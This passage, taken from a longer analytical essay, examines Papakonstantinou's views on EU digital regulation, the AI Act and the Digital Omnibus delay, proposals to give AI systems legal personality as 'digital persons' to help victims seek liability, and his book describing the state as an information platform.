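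They therefore approve of act-ification, tolerate brutality within limits and call mimesis "ultimately a bad thing". Their conclusion about mimesis is milder, however, and they ask for more research into whether the GDPR's system is worth copying. They insist that the names are only labels, but "brutality" is a strong word for something they consider necessary, and it makes the article sound more hostile to the EU than it is.

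### The 2021 warning about AI

Papakonstantinou argued against a GDPR for AI about two months before the Commission proposed its law. The Danish outlet DataTech interviewed him for *EU forsøger at gentage GDPR-modellen for AI* (Boye, 2021), published on 25 February. He criticised a European Parliament resolution that divided responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

His first reason was that these people could be anywhere in the world. He said the GDPR works well when the controller is a local employer or bank, but much less well when it is Facebook, and that not everyone can take Facebook to court as the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems did. His other main reason was that AI is too varied for one law. The GDPR covers every sector but always deals with the same activity, the use of personal data, whereas AI has many functions and nobody can predict how it will develop.

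He also drew a lesson from the 1960s and 1970s, when lawyers had to deal with software and computerised personal data. They stretched existing law, mainly copyright, to cover software, an approach that in his view has led to many lawsuits and never really worked. For personal data they created new law, which eventually became the GDPR. The comparison is debatable, since the software industry has grown enormously under copyright. But the comparison does explain how he can admire the GDPR and still oppose copying it, because he admires lawmakers for building something new.

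His alternative was to give AI systems a legal status, the "digital person", so that each country would have a registered entity people could hold responsible. Lawmakers could then write separate rules for fields such as tax, education and employment. He accepted that the rules would differ between countries and called this normal. That is a large concession, because in 2016 he and De Hert had welcomed the GDPR largely for being a regulation, which would end most such differences in data protection. At the least, he wanted to test the idea in a "legal sandbox", a limited trial like those for financial technology, alongside the ordinary legislation.

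The AI Act partly addresses his objections. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, and a deployer like Maria's bank is often local. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) praises the Act's regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing as ways to keep it adaptable. But these sandboxes test AI products under the existing rules, whereas Papakonstantinou wanted to test a new legal status. The Act's drafting also supports his point about unpredictability. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

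### The Digital Omnibus

In 2022 Papakonstantinou and De Hert expected all three features to last and read them as signs of a newly confident EU legislator. The AI Act kept its name when the EU adopted it in 2024. An early 2026 article on the European law site Jean Monnet Saar describes it as a law "in the spirit of the 'act-ification'" of EU law, but also finds that the work on AI law has stalled.

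The cause was the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify its digital laws. The part on AI became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Papakonstantinou's prediction that the GDPR model would not work for AI therefore remains largely untested.

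Critics disagree about how much the Omnibus matters. The law firm Kennedys found in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal dealt with timing and procedure and left the Act's risk categories and main duties unchanged. A contributor to Verfassungsblog who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Papakonstantinou returned to the three features in a talk in March 2025, according to VUB, and he is a co-author of the VUB series' review of EU AI law in 2025. The 2022 article's implications for the Omnibus are inferences, though, and he might not draw the same conclusions.

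The delay fits poorly with the idea of a confident legislator, since the EU postponed the core of its best-known technology law days before it was due to apply. It also gives national governments more time to adapt, which should make any brutality less severe. Many needed the time because most were behind schedule in choosing their AI authorities in 2025. France planned to share the work among existing authorities, so the "completely new" state machinery that the two authors expected from the draft has not appeared everywhere.

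Supervision has moved further from the GDPR, which relies on national authorities. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Exceptions cover areas such as policing, border control and finance, so Maria's bank would stay under national supervision. In August 2026 the Commission also gained powers to demand access to the most advanced AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. An office this small could easily disappoint the public as Papakonstantinou and De Hert feared, even though its design owes little to the GDPR.

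The data part of the package would go further against the trend they described. It would merge EU laws on non-personal data into the Data Act, according to the Delors Centre, so the Data Governance Act, their clearest example of mimesis, would no longer be a separate law. The Commission also plans to complete a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of all these laws in early 2027.

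## Legal personality for AI, and the state as an information platform

In 2021, Papakonstantinou recommended creating a digital person instead of a GDPR for AI. He and De Hert had proposed the idea in 2018 to settle what a computer program is in the eyes of the law. Papakonstantinou has since asked a similar question about the state. He answered that it is an information platform, which also led him back to computer programs.

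### Digital persons

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The law grants it to humans ("natural persons") and to "legal persons" such as companies and associations. A company can own a van, sign a lease and defend itself in court, although it has no mind. In *Structuring modern life running on software* (2018), Papakonstantinou and De Hert wanted to add a third category, the digital person, for some computer programs.

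They argued that software had outgrown intellectual property law and taken on an artificial life of its own. Among other signs, they noted that Saudi Arabia had given nationality to a robot and Bill Gates had suggested taxing robots. Neither is good evidence, since one country's gesture does not change what a robot can do, and the robots' owners would presumably pay the tax. The comparison with companies is better. Lawmakers gave companies legal personality because people wanted to make a profit, not because companies were alive, so they could do the same for software if it were useful enough.

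In *Should we grant Tax Numbers to Robots?*, a lecture for the University of Patras, Papakonstantinou (2021) described how a government might give a program legal personality by granting it a unique tax number and the right to exist and make transactions. Any human who completed the paperwork could create and own such a digital person. His examples included drones, self-driving cars, robots and AI. A program's status would depend on registration, not on how intelligent it was. His slides do not list a digital person's duties, but the tax number suggests that it would pay tax. It would presumably also have to keep its contracts, since the right to make them would otherwise be of little use.

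His main reason was that ordinary people needed new legal tools. In his view, corporations had taken over company law and intellectual property law, and most individuals took part in the digital economy only by owning shares. Digital persons might not change this, because an individual can already set up a company to own a program, and a large corporation could have its staff register thousands of digital persons.

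### The dispute with the European Parliament

The European Parliament suggested a similar idea in 2017, when it said that "at least the most sophisticated robots" might become electronic persons in the long run. But in October 2020 it rejected legal personality for AI in three resolutions, on ethics, liability and intellectual property. A month later, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) called this a mistake.

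They began with Frits Hondius, a pioneer of European data protection law, who had asked in 1980 when computers required new law and when lawyers could apply or adapt the old. He thought that existing law was enough for contract liability, and he already drew the contrast between software and personal data that Papakonstantinou used in 2021. He set three conditions for new law:

- The problem falls outside every branch of law, or under several branches at once, none of which solves all of it.
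- It is important, affects broad sections of society and is likely to last.
- The new law results in basic principles that the country's constitution and legal system sanction.

Papakonstantinou and de Hert believe that AI meets all three conditions. For the first, they rely on the Parliament's list of laws that AI affects, from consumer protection to product safety. But the Parliament mentioned only "concerns" that these laws might no longer be adequate, and they treat this as a finding that none of them is. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, agrees that AI arguably meets the conditions but sees a difficulty with the third, because a real legal innovation changes the system that is supposed to sanction it.

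A bigger gap in the argument is that Hondius's conditions help to decide whether a problem needs new law, but not which law it needs. The AI Act is also new law, and it meets the conditions about as well as legal personality would.

The two authors make a stronger argument about consciousness. The Parliament had insisted that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The authors reply that companies have no conscience either, and that humans would run digital persons just as they run companies.

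Papakonstantinou and de Hert are less convincing on intellectual property. The Parliament feared that legal personality for AI would weaken the incentives for human creators. They call this protectionism and predict that it will fail, as it did for Europe's old telephone companies. But copyright exists partly to encourage people to create, and that reason doesn't apply to a program, so refusing it copyright is not much like protecting a telephone monopoly.

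### Who pays for the damage?

The main dispute is about liability. The Parliament thought someone who builds, deploys or interferes with an AI system is nearly always behind the damage it causes, though it admitted that tracing the damage to that person could be very difficult or even impossible. Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that legal personality would help victims by giving them one identifiable opponent nearby, which they call "proximity".

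Suppose an AI system controls the boiler in a block of flats in Athens. One freezing night it shuts the boiler down, and the pipes burst in Eleni's flat. An American company built the AI model, an Irish company turned it into a heating product, and a Greek firm runs it in the building.

If the system has no legal personality, Eleni has to find out whose mistake it was. The Greek firm blames the product, the Irish company blames the model, and the American company blames the way the others used it. She may need a lawyer and a technical expert before she knows whom to sue.

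With legal personality, the heating system has a Greek tax number and Eleni can sue it in Athens. The three companies can argue later about how to share the cost. But she still has to collect her money. According to Mocanu, the EU lost interest in electronic persons mainly because liability means little unless the liable person has assets. If the system's owner has put only €500 in its account, that may be all Eleni can collect if she wins.

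Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for cars. But they could just as easily require the Greek firm to buy it and make the firm liable for the damage. Eleni could then sue a local defendant who can pay, without the law having to create a new kind of legal person.

Papakonstantinou and de Hert admit that people could use AI's legal personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that AI should perhaps not have legal personality in such cases. The concession is larger than they make it sound, because these are some of the uses in which AI can do the most harm.

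The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two co-authors argued in 2017 that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighs any moral interests that legal personality might protect, and that earlier legal fictions of this kind had sometimes led to abuse. The objection about accountability applies to Papakonstantinou and De Hert's position, but the one about moral interests hardly does, because they want to protect the people AI harms rather than AI itself.

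Bryson put the objection more strongly in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* in May 2026. Bryson writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that anything a manufacturer can quickly copy would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". The first claim doesn't settle the matter, since a company is not a human's peer either and its legal personality is still useful in law. The second claim is stronger, because an owner could divide a risky business among a thousand digital persons, each with an almost empty account. People already do this with shell companies, but copying software is much easier.

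Some scholars look for a status between a thing and a full legal person. Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, distinguishes three sources of risk: programs that make decisions on their own, close cooperation between people and programs, and closely connected computer systems. Digital persons are best suited to the first. If Eleni's boiler stopped because the heating system misunderstood a signal from the electricity company's AI, there might be no single program to blame, and she would again have to work out whom to sue.

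Mocanu recounts the 2020 case for legal personality with some sympathy but explores partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law. A program would have only the rights and duties that suit its role. The heating system, for example, could owe compensation but not own copyright. This would address the Parliament's worry about human creators, but the program might still have no money to pay compensation.

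EU law has not moved towards digital persons. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on AI systems. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so Eleni could claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, though she would still have to show that the software was defective. In 2022, Mocanu thought it was too early to treat the Parliament's change of mind as final, because its 2017 text had been about the long run.

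### The state as an information platform

Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Archipelago, and the information platform that is the state*, sets out a political philosophy based on two premises, that states are information platforms for their citizens and that only humans need to "augment" their information processing. The book is open access and has 501 pages, about half of them notes and bibliography.

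In the book, Papakonstantinou applies the word "processing" to everything that living beings do, including thinking. He starts from the GDPR's list of things people do with data, such as collecting, storing and using them, and adds the creation of information. Augmenting one's processing means processing information that is new to oneself. A program that answers questions from one fixed set of phone numbers processes more with each question but never augments its processing.

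His argument that states are natural goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans constantly need to process new information. Each does so for his or her own purposes, unlike bees in a hive.
2. They therefore need to be individuals whom others can tell apart.
3. A name can identify someone outside the family only if there is a register behind it. When John talks to Maria, a silent third party guarantees that each is who he or she claims to be.
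4. This third party is the state, which gives every person a name and a citizenship at birth.
5. States therefore appeared as soon as humans had language and names, perhaps more than 200,000 years ago. Writing later gave them an administration and a territory.

Papakonstantinou therefore rejects social contract theory, the view that a state rests on an agreement among people, usually for a purpose such as security. If individuals and states appeared together, nobody could have agreed to create the first state. He also complains that the theory encourages people to wonder whether something better than states might exist, and blames it for a "malaise" that has lasted 2,500 years.

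Even if the malaise is real, it would not make the theory false. The historical argument is also less damaging than he suggests, because philosophers such as Kant and Rawls used the contract mainly to test whether political arrangements are just, and a state as old as language could still fail that test.

Papakonstantinou distinguishes the state, which has no will of its own, from the government that controls it, and he writes that the needs of governments and citizens can never be reconciled. This distinction makes it harder to avoid the question of why people should obey a government, which is much of what social contract theory tries to explain.

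Papakonstantinou's claim that states are natural also depends heavily on how he defines them. An extended family that names its members counts as a state, and he even accepts that a wolf pack is one, with smell in place of names. The sociologist Max Weber's better-known definition requires an organisation that claims a monopoly on legitimate force. Papakonstantinou objects that this fits only modern states and leaves open who decides what is legitimate. These objections are fair, but Weber's definition, unlike Papakonstantinou's, distinguishes a state from a family.

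The premise about humans is doubtful too. A crow that learns to open a new kind of bin is processing information that is new to it. Papakonstantinou could reply that the crow only wants food. His main evidence, human history and culture, shows that humans learn far more than other animals, but not that only humans need to learn.

### Online platforms and failed states

A large social network is a hard case for the definition because it gives people login names, keeps records about them and provides the setting in which they communicate. Papakonstantinou compares an email address to a name and a citizenship joined by the @ sign. He argues that platforms still differ from states because they rely on state-issued credentials and do not identify people uniquely, since one person can have several profiles. He adds that people also live in the physical world, where they have to buy groceries. He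 compares today's platforms to the trading companies of the colonial era.

These replies depend on how platforms work now, as Papakonstantinou acknowledges by adding "for the moment". A platform that scanned every new user's iris, allowed one account per person and never asked for a passport would identify people uniquely without a state's help. He could still answer that nobody is born into a platform. This is probably his best defence, but it makes his account of the state depend more on birth than on processing information.

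The book's treatment of collapsed states is less consistent. Papakonstantinou calls a state legitimate if it can create, store and pass on information about its citizens, and he rejects "failed state" as a political and arbitrary term. On his account, if a war destroys a country's registers and it can no longer issue birth certificates or passports, the state loses its legitimacy but still exists because it still has citizens. This reasonably describes people who keep their nationality while their government collapses. But he also writes that a state without legitimacy may continue to perform all three operations, which contradicts his definition.

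By the same test, a dictatorship with excellent records is legitimate. Papakonstantinou would probably accept this, because he treats legitimacy as a fact about what a state can do and leaves morality for another book. But his concept of legitimacy therefore can't tell us whether a state's rule is morally justified, which is what most people use the word to ask.

Stateless people are a more direct problem, because he claims that no human has ever been stateless. In a note, he says that people go unregistered because they or their parents chose not to register in the face of various obstacles, not because they had no option to. This does not explain the Rohingya of Myanmar, most of whom have no citizenship because the country denies it to them.

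### The EU as an archipelago

According to Papakonstantinou, states themselves still live in a "state of nature", with nothing above them to guarantee who they are. One state can refuse to accept that another exists, and the UN only gives them a place to talk and cooperate. He considers the EU the first exception, an archipelago whose islands have moved closer together without merging.

When Belgium deals with Italy, the EU silently guarantees each to the other, as a state does for two individuals. When Belgium deals with Canada, the two countries have to rely on treaties on particular subjects. Papakonstantinou describes this as the difference between integration and interoperability. Interoperable systems exchange information through narrow channels, whereas integrated systems share some parts. He distinguishes the EU from a federation because its member countries still grant their own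 citizenships. Unlike an empire, the EU also has no dominant state at its centre.

The comparison with individuals does not quite work, because the EU has made relations between its members much closer but did not give them their identities. Belgium and Italy recognised each other long before the EU existed, a country must already be a state before it can join, and Britain remained just as identifiable after leaving.

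Papakonstantinou also writes that the EU built its archipelago through regulation, and that regulation involves violence, although it hurts people "infinitely less" than war. New members must adopt all EU law. This resembles the regulatory brutality that he and De Hert described in 2022, and he again seems to consider it an acceptable drawback.

### Computer programs as artificial Beings

*Archipelago* divides the world into Beings, which process information because they have needs, and Things, which do not. Humans, animals, companies and states are Beings. Papakonstantinou puts computer programs, language and money in an intermediate group of "artificial Beings". A knife is made for cutting, but people can use programs, language and money for an almost unlimited number of purposes, and he thinks this gives them an artificial will, although they have no need to survive.

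The idea that software has a kind of life goes back to the 2018 article. The new classification, however, weakens the case for digital persons, which relied on the similarity between programs and companies. In the book, companies belong to a different group from programs because they consist of humans and cannot exist without them. Programs are closer to money and language, which nobody proposes to give legal personality.

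Papakonstantinou mentions legal personality for programs while discussing dogs. He argues that humans have named and registered dogs, but this has not led to a dog culture because it serves human needs, not those of dogs. Legal personality for programs would likewise change conditions only for humans. This agrees with the 2020 argument, which was not about the interests of AI.

His discussion of AI assistants gives a new reason to register programs. People have always dealt with a human, animal or organisation they could identify, whereas Siri and ChatGPT each hold personal conversations with huge numbers of people. He calls them "essentially nameless", because they are whatever their makers decide each time, and thinks this partly explains the fear of AI. A tax number would give such a program an official identity. But if the program has no fixed form, a registrar would have to decide whether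 to register the model, each copy or each conversation.

The book's account of territory fits the earlier proposal better. Papakonstantinou writes that a company has to establish itself in another country to do business there, while a program can work abroad and remain under the control of its creator's state. He calls this digital colonialism. One remedy would be to require the program to register as a digital person wherever it operates, which would also give people like Eleni the local opponent that he and De Hert wanted for them in 2020.
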